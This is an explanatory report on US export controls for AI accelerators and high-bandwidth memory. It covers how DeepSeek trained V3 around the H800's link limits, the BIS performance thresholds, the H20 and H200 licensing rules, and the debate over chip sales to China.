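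According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.79 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour). In the later hardware paper, Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which allows a rough check of that total. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours on 2,048 accelerators. Most of the remaining hours went into training the model to handle longer texts. The daily rate is therefore consistent with the reported total, although both figures come from DeepSeek.

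Each H800 sustained about 385 teraflops, or 39% of its 16-bit peak. (The paper also gives 432 teraflops and 44%, which include unneeded comparisons between tokens.) Training for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 reached 20 to 33% on the same number of accelerators, which had full-speed NVLink. DeepSeek's percentage somewhat overstates its efficiency, because V3 did much of its calculation at 8 bits, where the H800's peak is twice as high.

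DeepSeek's first decision was to train without tensor parallelism, the form of parallelism that relies most on the scale-up network. Zhao and colleagues explain that it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth, though DeepSeek still used it in some cases to generate text faster. For training, DeepSeek combined pipeline parallelism with expert parallelism.

Expert parallelism moved much of the traffic to the scale-out network. DeepSeek gave each server eight InfiniBand cards, one per accelerator, to make up for the slower NVLink. In each direction, a card carries 50 GB/s, of which the engineers expected to use about 40, while NVLink carries 200 GB/s, of which they could use about 160. Data therefore moved about four times as fast within a server as between servers.

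DeepSeek's engineers designed the model around this ratio. Each expert layer has a shared expert that processes every token and 256 other experts, of which the model chooses eight for each token. The 256 experts are spread over eight servers, with 32 on each. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, and the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the accelerators that hold its experts.

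Suppose each accelerator processes 4,096 tokens, and each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which are sent to the experts at 8 bits each and returned at 16. With four servers per token, an accelerator sends at most 344 MB per expert layer in the forward pass, which takes 8.6 milliseconds at 40 GB/s. Eight servers would double both figures. However, the four-server limit means the model can't always use the eight experts it would otherwise choose.

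Even after this saving, the accelerators would lose a lot of time if they had to wait for every transfer. DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which lets an accelerator work on one microbatch while data for another is in transit. The schedule also shortens, but does not remove, the idle periods while the pipeline fills and empties. The accelerators were idle for 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second training step, or about 10% of the time.

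Overlapping communication with calculation takes up part of the processor. An H800 has 132 cores (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors), and during training DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them to communication. These cores passed data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the results from the experts, and converted numbers between formats, so they were not available for the model's own calculations. When DeepSeek's models generate text for users, the network cards handle these transfers by themselves, and all the cores can calculate.

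Finally, DeepSeek halved the data sent to the experts by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The results return at 16 bits to preserve their accuracy. DeepSeek also did many of the matrix multiplications at 8 bits, which reduced memory use and computation. In trials on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

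They also tested a format that stores the logarithm of each number and found it more accurate than ordinary 8-bit formats. But converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication, so they did not use the format.

### What the engineers say they lost

Zhao and colleagues call the reduction in NVLink bandwidth significant and say it was a challenge for demanding workloads. They report that the lower bandwidth kept them from using tensor parallelism efficiently and forced them to use part of the processor for communication and write complicated software to pass data between two networks with very different speeds.

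Not all of this is due to the export rule. The rule reduced NVLink's bandwidth, but the InfiniBand cards were the same 400-gigabit model that many H100 clusters use. If a token's eight experts are on four servers, the token goes to two experts on average at each server it reaches over InfiniBand. NVLink then carries about twice as much data as InfiniBand but is four times as fast, so it is busy only about half as long. For this part of the work, the H100's faster NVLink would have been idle even longer, and InfiniBand would still have been the bottleneck.

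The same is true of text generation. The paper estimates that with 50 GB/s between accelerators, V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for one user. With Nvidia's later GB200 system, which connects 72 accelerators by NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200 tokens per second. The difference comes mostly from extending fast links beyond a single server. An H100 server with eight accelerators and the same InfiniBand cards would also be limited to 67 tokens per second.

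The engineers ask for future hardware to include a separate processor for network traffic and to merge the scale-up and scale-out networks. Both changes would help H100 users as much as H800 users.

Cluster size may have been a greater constraint. DeepSeek's network design could in theory connect 16,384 accelerators, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". It did not specify which. DeepSeek may have been unable to buy more H800s after the October 2023 revision, or it may have been limited by the control on supercomputers, which also had a threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H800s would reach that threshold with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

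### Why BIS removed the link condition

BIS announced in October 2023 that it would remove the link condition. This was 14 months before DeepSeek released V3, so the decision can't have been based on that model. The computing threshold stayed at 4,800, which the A800 and H800 already exceeded, so removing the link condition was enough to bring them under control. Chen and Hsiao (2023), in *US export curbs on chips to impact China's data center infrastructure*, expected the change to affect Intel's Gaudi 2 as well. BIS also added thresholds for slower chips, which the next section covers.

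The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that other chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It wanted to cover chips below the 2022 thresholds that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The bureau did not mention links between chips in either statement, but the A800 and H800 fit both descriptions, and CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the limit on bandwidth between chips.

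The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted a simpler test. Companies had complained that the 2022 measures were hard to calculate, and one asked how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS wrote in its published reply that it "retains this parameter". That appears to be a mistake, because the revised conditions in the same document contain no transfer rate. CSET reports that BIS removed it, as do Chen and Hsiao.

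Under the 2022 rule, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by reducing either of two chip properties. The new rule required a chip to stay below limits on both computing speed and performance density. An administration official told Export Compliance Daily that it set a "bright line restriction" on chips that exceed either limit.

Removing the link condition also extended the controls to the RTX 4090, which had been outside them only because its links were slow. The same revision introduced the notification exception for gaming cards.

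### How much the limit slowed training

Perhaps the 600 GB/s limit was too high to slow training much. In the previous section's example of a 70-billion-parameter model, reducing NVLink from the H100's speed to the H800's made each sequence take at most 17% longer, even with tensor parallelism and no overlap. Training slowed severely only at 50 GB/s one-way, a quarter of the H800's speed. DeepSeek's results fit this view, since NVLink seems to have had spare capacity.

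But the links between chips had capacity to spare partly because DeepSeek had kept tensor parallelism off them. The V3 run is therefore also consistent with the bandwidth limit having hindered DeepSeek, with good engineering reducing the effect. With full-speed links, the company might have divided the model differently, used fewer pipeline stages and had less idle time. It might also have needed fewer engineers.

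The hardware paper gives figures for two sources of lost training speed. If no accelerator had ever been idle in the pipeline, each step would have been about 10% shorter. If the 20 communication cores had all been free to calculate, the processor would have had 18% more cores for the model. By a rough estimate, these changes together would have made training at most about 30% faster. H100s would have achieved only part of that gain, because they also need pipelines and communication cores. The estimate leaves out any time the accelerators spent waiting for data, which the paper does not report separately.

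By comparison, a chip that Nvidia had slowed to the computing threshold would have had less than a third of the H100's speed. DeepSeek would have needed more than three times as many to do the same calculation in the same time. The 600 GB/s limit on links was much weaker than the 4,800 limit on computing speed, and BIS had let manufacturers choose which one to meet.

The estimate can't replace a direct comparison. DeepSeek has not published a run of the same model on H100s, and other companies' runs differ in model, number formats, software and cluster size. These differences can matter a lot. Apertus, for example, was trained on a cluster with faster links but achieved lower utilization.

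The reported cost doesn't settle the question either. In its technical report, DeepSeek priced the 2.79 million GPU-hours at 2 dollars each, for a total of about 5.6 million dollars, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Critics have objected that a figure for one training run also leaves out salaries and the price of buying and running a cluster, so it is a poor measure of what the model cost the company.

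The most important omission for judging the export rule is the experiments. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each technique extensively on small models, then briefly at larger scale, before combining the techniques in one full run. If slower links mainly meant more engineering time and trial runs for DeepSeek, little of that extra work would show up in the final run's GPU-hours.

Other companies don't have to repeat all of this work. DeepSeek has published its communication software and its 8-bit matrix routines, so a team with H800s can start from working code. But a fixed limit would have become stricter with each new generation of chips. The A800 had two thirds of the A100's NVLink bandwidth, and the H800 had 44% of the H100's. With the same 400 GB/s, a Chinese version of the accelerators in the GB200 system would have had 22%.

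## The H20 and H200: compute thresholds and memory bandwidth

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, which left computing speed and performance density as the only measures of a processor. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for China with about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20, by letter and without changing the published thresholds. A few months later the US government agreed to grant licences. Since January 2026 BIS has also considered applications for the much faster H200. By November few H200s had reached mainland China, because the Chinese government was holding most of them back.

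### The thresholds of October 2023

Paragraph a of entry 3A090 covers the stronger data-centre chips, which need an ordinary licence. Paragraph b covers weaker ones, which sellers could send to China after notifying BIS. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's two tests.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
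| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The density tests keep buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Without them, a designer could have used the H100's technology to make a chip with a TPP of 4,700. At the H100's density of 19.4, it would need only about 240 square millimetres of silicon. Three or four such chips would match an H100 and use about as much silicon in total, so the buyer would pay extra only for packaging and links.

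The 2023 thresholds make this much more expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 now avoids the entry only if its density is below 1.6, which takes 3,000 square millimetres of logic die, nearly four times the H100's area. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, which takes 750 square millimetres. A manufacturer can therefore sell a chip without a licence that has about 15% of the H100's speed and a die almost as large.

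Below a TPP of 1,600 there is no density test. Nvidia's L2, with a TPP of about 1,540, is in this range. A chip just under the limit could measure about 82 square millimetres at the H100's density, and ten would match an H100. The designer can't combine several of these chips on one circuit board, because the whole board then counts as one chip. To match an H100, the buyer therefore needs ten boards and a larger network to join them.

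Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall under the entry only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, a slower version of its gaming card, to stay just below that threshold. The thresholds also cover some general-purpose processors, because these now include units for matrix multiplication. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors qualified for the notification procedure, while Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full licence. Makers of such processors rarely publish their speed in TOPS, so CSET calculated it by multiplying the operations each core does per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock rate. A 64-core Xeon that does 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle at 2.9 gigahertz reaches 380 trillion operations per second, a TPP of about 3,040. CSET thinks BIS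 probably did not intend to control these processors and expects US companies to make versions for China with the matrix units disabled.

### Why the H20 did not need a licence at first

The H20 does about 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370. According to CSET, Nvidia made it by disabling parts of a more powerful chip. The die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, and the disabled parts count towards that area. Its performance density is therefore 2,370 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

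The H20's TPP of 2,370 is less than half of what the first test in paragraph a requires. It is above the 1,600 in the second test, but the chip's density of 2.9 is well below the required 5.92. In paragraph b, the H20 falls short of the first test by about 1% on TPP and of the second by about 9% on density. The chip was therefore outside 3A090, and the narrow margins suggest that Nvidia designed it around paragraph b.

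These tests don't measure memory or chip-to-chip links, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce either. The H20 has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory that delivers about 4 TB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. Its NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, counting both directions, the same as the H100's. NVLink on the H800, which Nvidia designed for the 2022 rule, ran at only 400 GB/s.

### Generating text on the H20

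The H20 can do only 37 operations for each byte its memory delivers, while the H100 can do 295. Training and processing prompts need far more than 37 operations per byte, so the H20 is slow at both. Text generation often needs fewer, and then the H20's faster memory gives it an advantage.

The table compares eight of each chip running the 70-billion-parameter model from the section on training, with sequences of 8,192 tokens. It assumes that memory and logic dies reach their peak speeds and that links cause no delay, so real systems would be slower.

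| Sequences at the same time | Eight H100s, tokens per second | Eight H20s, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 220 |
| 64 | 5,500 | 6,600 |
| 185 | 7,800 | 7,300 |

With one sequence, both groups spend almost all their time reading weights, and the H20s are about a fifth faster. They still have that lead with 64 sequences. At 185, about the most that fit in the H100s' memory, the H20s are limited by the speed of their logic dies, while the H100s are still limited by memory bandwidth.

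In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, states that the H20 outperforms the H100 at running models. This is true when models generate long answers for a moderate number of users, but short sequences leave room in memory for larger batches, which need more calculation per byte read from memory. With 300 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the H100s would generate about four times as many tokens per second as the H20s.

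The H20's weakness is clearest when processing prompts. An 8,192-token prompt requires about 1.15 quadrillion operations, which take eight H100s at least 0.15 seconds and eight H20s about one second. A company with both chips could process prompts on the H100s and generate answers on the H20s.

DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the peak computing speed of the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3. The real difference would be somewhat smaller, because the H20's memory and links are fast relative to its computing speed, so it would spend less time waiting for data. The H20 is better suited to reinforcement learning than to ordinary training. In the run that *Miles v0.1* describes, half of the accelerators only generated text, which H20s could have done.

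### The licence letters of April 2025

BIS can require a licence for a particular product by writing to its manufacturer, without amending the control list. It did this for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia disclosed the letter in a filing to investors on the 15th of that month. According to the filing, the government required a licence to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, and the same applied to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

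Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. AMD reported a new licence requirement for its MI308, also a chip for China, and expected charges of up to $800 million.

The letters restored a control on links, 18 months after BIS had announced the end of the first one, and added a control on a processor's memory bandwidth. Neither company's filing gave a numerical limit, and BIS did not publish one. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the memory limit was 1.4 TB/s, about a third of the H20's bandwidth. It also reported that the RTX 6000D, a new Nvidia card for China with ordinary graphics memory, had 1,398 GB/s. If both figures are correct, Nvidia designed the card to fall just under the unpublished limit.

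The government reversed its position within months. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences for the H20, and AMD expected the same for the MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. IFP objects that this ranking doesn't account for how well the chip runs models. In August officials told Nvidia that they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, though the company reported that no regulation required it to pay.

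By then the obstacle was in China, where regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, according to IFP. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Chief financial officer Colette Kress reported total revenue of $57 billion for that quarter in NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

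### The limits of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed in January did not change the 3A090 thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications for chips above those thresholds case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips that reach either figure still face a presumption of denial.

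| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6.5 TB/s) | Review for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6 TB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8 TB/s | Presumption of denial |

The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. The MI325X is only 1% below the TPP limit and 8% below the memory bandwidth limit. BIS names it as an example of a qualifying chip, so the agency probably chose both limits to include it. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, exceeds both.

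The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory (141 GB) and 43% more bandwidth. Eight H200s hold 1,128 GB, just enough for the example model's 1.12 TB of weights, gradients and optimizer data. The same model would need at least 14 H100s. For a single user, eight H200s could generate about 270 tokens per second, compared with 190 for eight H100s. The 2023 thresholds don't distinguish between the two chips, and both qualify for case-by-case review under the January limits.

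Total DRAM bandwidth includes both high-bandwidth memory in the package and separate memory chips such as GDDR, the type used on gaming cards, so a designer can't avoid the limit by switching to another kind of DRAM. If a processor reaches memory elsewhere over a link, the manufacturer must count that traffic as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

That choice leaves a possible gap, because the rule doesn't limit interconnect bandwidth. A designer could attach extra memory over a fast link and count the traffic as interconnect. For now the gain would be small, since the H200's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, while its own memory delivers 4.8 TB/s. Officials would also see the interconnect bandwidth, because the applicant must declare it and the laboratory must check it.

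The same applies to the capacity of the memory inside the package. The applicant declares it and the laboratory tests it, but no value disqualifies a chip. A chip could therefore have twice the H200's memory and twice its NVLink speed and still qualify for case-by-case review. Officials can consider both when deciding on a licence, though the rule sets no weight for either.

### Volume caps and laboratory tests

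The rule also limits quantity. For each product, the combined TPP of chips sent to China and Macau may be at most half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the country to the date of the application. If US customers had received 1 million H200s for domestic use, the cap would be 500,000.

A chip sold only in China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero. The rule's summary also restricts case-by-case review to chips on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Tom's Hardware argues that the cap favours Nvidia and AMD, because a small company would first have to win US customers from them. Its conclusion that companies can no longer sell reduced versions made only for China is true only of chips that need a licence, since those below the 3A090 thresholds have no cap.

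Applicants must certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for US users. They must provide supporting data, but the rule does not specify how to show what a factory would otherwise have made.

Each shipment must be tested in the United States by a laboratory that has its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip, as long as it chooses the sample itself. Chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan therefore enter the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

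Other conditions apply to the buyer. The chips must not go to military users. The applicant must list remote customers from China and seven other places, describe the site's physical security and explain how the buyer checks its customers. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's agreement to pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. Once the hardware is in China, BIS has to rely largely on the buyer's records to learn whether it is complying.

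### The dispute over sales to China

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales earn money for US companies and keep China dependent on US technology. China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, according to IFP, and in late 2025 the company's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Chip designers use this income to develop their next products. CSET raised the same concern about general-purpose processors, since Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

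The argument about dependence is that Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips have to buy from Huawei and adapt their software, which gives Huawei income and experience. Huang argued that keeping US companies out helps their Chinese competitors. In *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Financial Express quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as expecting H200 sales under controlled conditions to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

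Opponents argue that every chip sold adds to China's computing power. IFP made the most detailed estimate in October 2025, when the government was reportedly considering sales of the B30A, a chip for China. According to press reports, the B30A would have one logic die and four memory stacks, half as many of each as Nvidia's leading B300, and would cost about half as much. IFP estimated its TPP at about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth at 4 TB/s.

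The B30A has half the speed of the B300, but this would be only a small handicap because a buyer could use twice as many chips. IFP assumed that servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%. For a B30A cluster of equal speed, it estimated that servers would cost 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much. The B30A cluster would cost 1.24 times as much in total, and IFP expects that Chinese subsidies could easily cover the difference.

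IFP then compared how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026, measured in B300 equivalents. It assumed that US companies would produce 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000, and that three quarters of the US-designed chips not sent to China would go to the United States. If no US-designed chips reached China, the United States would acquire 5.17 million, 31 times as many as China.

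| Scenario | US-designed chips that go to China | US advantage if production can grow | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without smuggling | None | 31 | 31 |
| Ban with smuggling | 4% of planned output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the last column, every chip sold to China is one that other customers don't get. IFP also considered a scenario in which all US chip companies sold large numbers of chips to China. In that scenario, China would acquire 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States if production could not grow.

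The advantage of 31 depends heavily on the estimate for Chinese production. If China made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the advantage would fall to about 15. The result for conservative sales would change much less, from 4.0 to 3.5, because Nvidia would supply most of China's computing power. IFP's conclusion that large sales would greatly reduce the US advantage therefore does not depend on a precise figure for Chinese production.

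The estimate depends on Chinese companies being able to import what they order. IFP expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or narrow because domestic production could not meet demand. A year later, Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports.

Much of the disagreement is about what limits Huawei's sales. Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei if it has too few customers, but mostly add to China's total supply of chips if Huawei can't make enough. IFP believes production is the limit. It estimates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic dies in 2025, after adjusting for quality, and that a much larger share of Chinese dies were defective. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever the United States allows. China's treatment of the H200 fits that expectation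 and weakens the case that US sales would keep China dependent.

Washington never approved sales of Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times article *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The B30A, a Blackwell chip, would also fail the January 2026 test because its TPP is above 21,000, though its memory bandwidth is well below the limit. The H200 has about half the B30A's TPP but a fifth more memory bandwidth, so the two chips would be closer in performance when generating text than when training.

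### H200 deliveries by November 2026

The United States approved H200 purchases by ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Shipments were slow to follow. In July 2026 a BIS official called H200 exports to China "minimal". That month, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China when it forecast total revenue of 108 billion dollars for the quarter to 25 October. It ended up selling China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips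 from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. According to Financial Express, Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share.

Beijing limited how many chips could enter the mainland. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models, according to a report by The Information cited in Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending approval to enter the mainland.

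The figure for Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the 2.4 billion dollars paid for 600,000 chips, each cost 4,000 dollars, but IFP cites 2025 prices of 40,000 to 55,000 dollars per H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, some may have come through other channels, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, the chips have a combined TPP equal to that of about 158,000 B300s, nearly as much as IFP expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips needed only Beijing's approval to move to mainland data centres.

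On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies were meanwhile ordering weaker Nvidia products. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about 11,400 dollars each, The Indian Express reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card complies with the export rules and performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which drew little interest from large Chinese companies a year earlier. The buyers wanted it mainly for running models. Nvidia warned that it could not guarantee the orders, and one person familiar with the matter expected buyers to receive only 5 to 10%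 of what they ordered.

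## High-bandwidth memory: controlled as a separate part, exempt inside a processor package

The limits on the H20 and H200 apply to finished accelerators. Chinese companies also design their own accelerators, most prominently Huawei's Ascend series, and these have depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. Since December 2024 the United States has required a licence to send HBM to China as a separate part. Memory already inside a processor package needs no licence of its own. Smugglers have reportedly used this exemption to bring HBM into China on otherwise unwanted processors.

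### How manufacturers build a stack

An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on a base die, which routes signals in and out of the stack. The DRAM dies come from the same kind of factory as ordinary computer memory, but the manufacturer also etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, are currently 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). The manufacturer then grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, exposes the ends of the vias from the back, cuts out the dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

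HBM is fast mostly because its connection is wide. An HBM3E stack, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has more than 1,000 wires, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. If 1,000 wires together carry 1,000 GB/s, each needs to carry only about 8 gigabits per second. That many wires can't run across an ordinary circuit board, so the stack has to sit next to the logic die.

SK hynix made the first HBM in 2013, after working on it with AMD. Grunewald and Akula (2026) report in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron now account for 97% of HBM wafer production. They trace this concentration to decades of competition in DRAM, which left South Korean and US companies in control. A newcomer needs a modern DRAM process and must then learn to stack the dies without ruining them.

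The second step is hard because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, about 70% of SK hynix's HBM3E stacks work, compared with 20 to 30% at ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. A moderate difference in yield per layer can produce a gap this large. If a stack had eight equally failure-prone layers, a 70% yield would mean that 96% of layers succeed, and a 25% yield would mean that 84% do.

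### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph c to entry 3A090. It covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres.

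BIS set the threshold by bandwidth density instead of total bandwidth because a designer could otherwise replace each controlled stack with several smaller ones at little extra cost. The entry also covers DRAM that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard if it exceeds the threshold. All HBM stacks in production in December 2024 exceeded it.

The memory stacks in two accelerators show how far HBM exceeded the threshold. Nvidia's B300 gets 8 TB/s from eight stacks of HBM3E, or 1,000 GB/s from each. Huawei's Ascend 910C gets about 3.2 TB/s from eight stacks of the older HBM2E, or 400 GB/s from each. The table assumes that a stack measures about 10 by 11 millimetres, though sizes vary somewhat between products.

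| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Density at 110 mm² | Area needed to escape the control | Area above which density is below 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 400 GB/s | 3.6 | 200 mm² | 121 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,000 GB/s | 9.1 | 500 mm² | 303 mm² |

An HBM2E stack would have to be almost twice its assumed size to fall outside the control, and an HBM3E stack more than four times. The wording of the entry is therefore stricter than *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) suggests. That analysis, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

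The foreign direct product rule brings Korean HBM stacks under US jurisdiction, but the 2024 text requires a licence for fewer destinations than it does for processors. A seller needs a licence to ship HBM to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company headquartered in one of them, wherever the delivery goes. Samsung can therefore send stacks to a Taiwanese company in Taiwan without a licence. For shipments to China, BIS presumes approval if the recipient and its ultimate parent are both headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and denial otherwise.

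### The exception for packaging sites

BIS created a licence exception so that foreign companies that have their chips packaged in China could keep sending memory there. It applies only to stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. By the estimate above, HBM3E is far above this limit and HBM2E is close to it. An original HBM2 stack, with a bandwidth of about 256 GB/s and a density of about 2.3, would qualify.

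To use the exception, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally, and its ultimate parent can't be in Macau or a D:5 country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the stacks must go straight to the packaging site. The exception excludes distributors, as well as Chinese sites that also make advanced chips.

If a US or allied company runs the packaging site, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other site must send the finished packages back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a red flag, which the exporter must resolve or report to BIS within 60 days. In both cases, the packaged processor must generally stay below the thresholds in 3A090.

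These conditions are meant mainly to prevent HBM stacks from being lost between the factory and the finished chip. They don't apply to packaging in Taiwan or South Korea, because sending HBM there doesn't require a licence.

### Limits on making DRAM

The same rule made it harder for China to produce its own HBM. US suppliers already needed a licence to equip Chinese factories for "advanced-node" chips, which for DRAM meant a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that manufacturers could greatly increase memory density while staying above 18 nanometres, by making cells more compact or stacking dies. DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

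The second test catches HBM because it divides capacity by footprint. A 16-gigabit die of 110 square millimetres stores only 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre, but a stack of eight stores 1.2. (A note to the definition gives the unit as gigabytes, but by that measure such a stack would stay below the threshold, so gigabits must be meant.)

BIS also restricted machines for etching through-silicon vias. The control covers tools that remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon per minute and make holes that are at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with depth varying by no more than 2% across a wafer. It exempts suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar export controls. As a result, a 2026 study of Huawei's chip production by the research organisation Epoch AI lists etching machines from the US company Lam Research as controlled but those from its Japanese competitor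 Tokyo Electron as available. Most of the machines that thin, cut and bond the dies face few restrictions or none.

China can also make some of the equipment itself. Zakaria notes that the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can make vias as narrow as 1 micrometre and several hundred micrometres deep, which exceeds what current HBM requires. He considers lithography the more serious obstacle. CXMT can probably produce several more generations of DRAM by exposing each layer repeatedly with older machines, but he expects it to stall at about HBM4E without the extreme ultraviolet machines that China can't buy.

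BIS did not include CXMT among the 140 names it added to the Entity List in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula attribute the omission to Japan, which they say lobbied against the listing because Tokyo Electron earned 45% of its revenue in China. They cite an estimate that CXMT had already bought enough equipment to make HBM until 2026 or 2027.

### When memory counts as part of a processor

A technical note in the entry for HBM excludes packages that contain both memory and logic "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Officials then classify these packages under paragraphs a and b, whose criteria do not cover memory.

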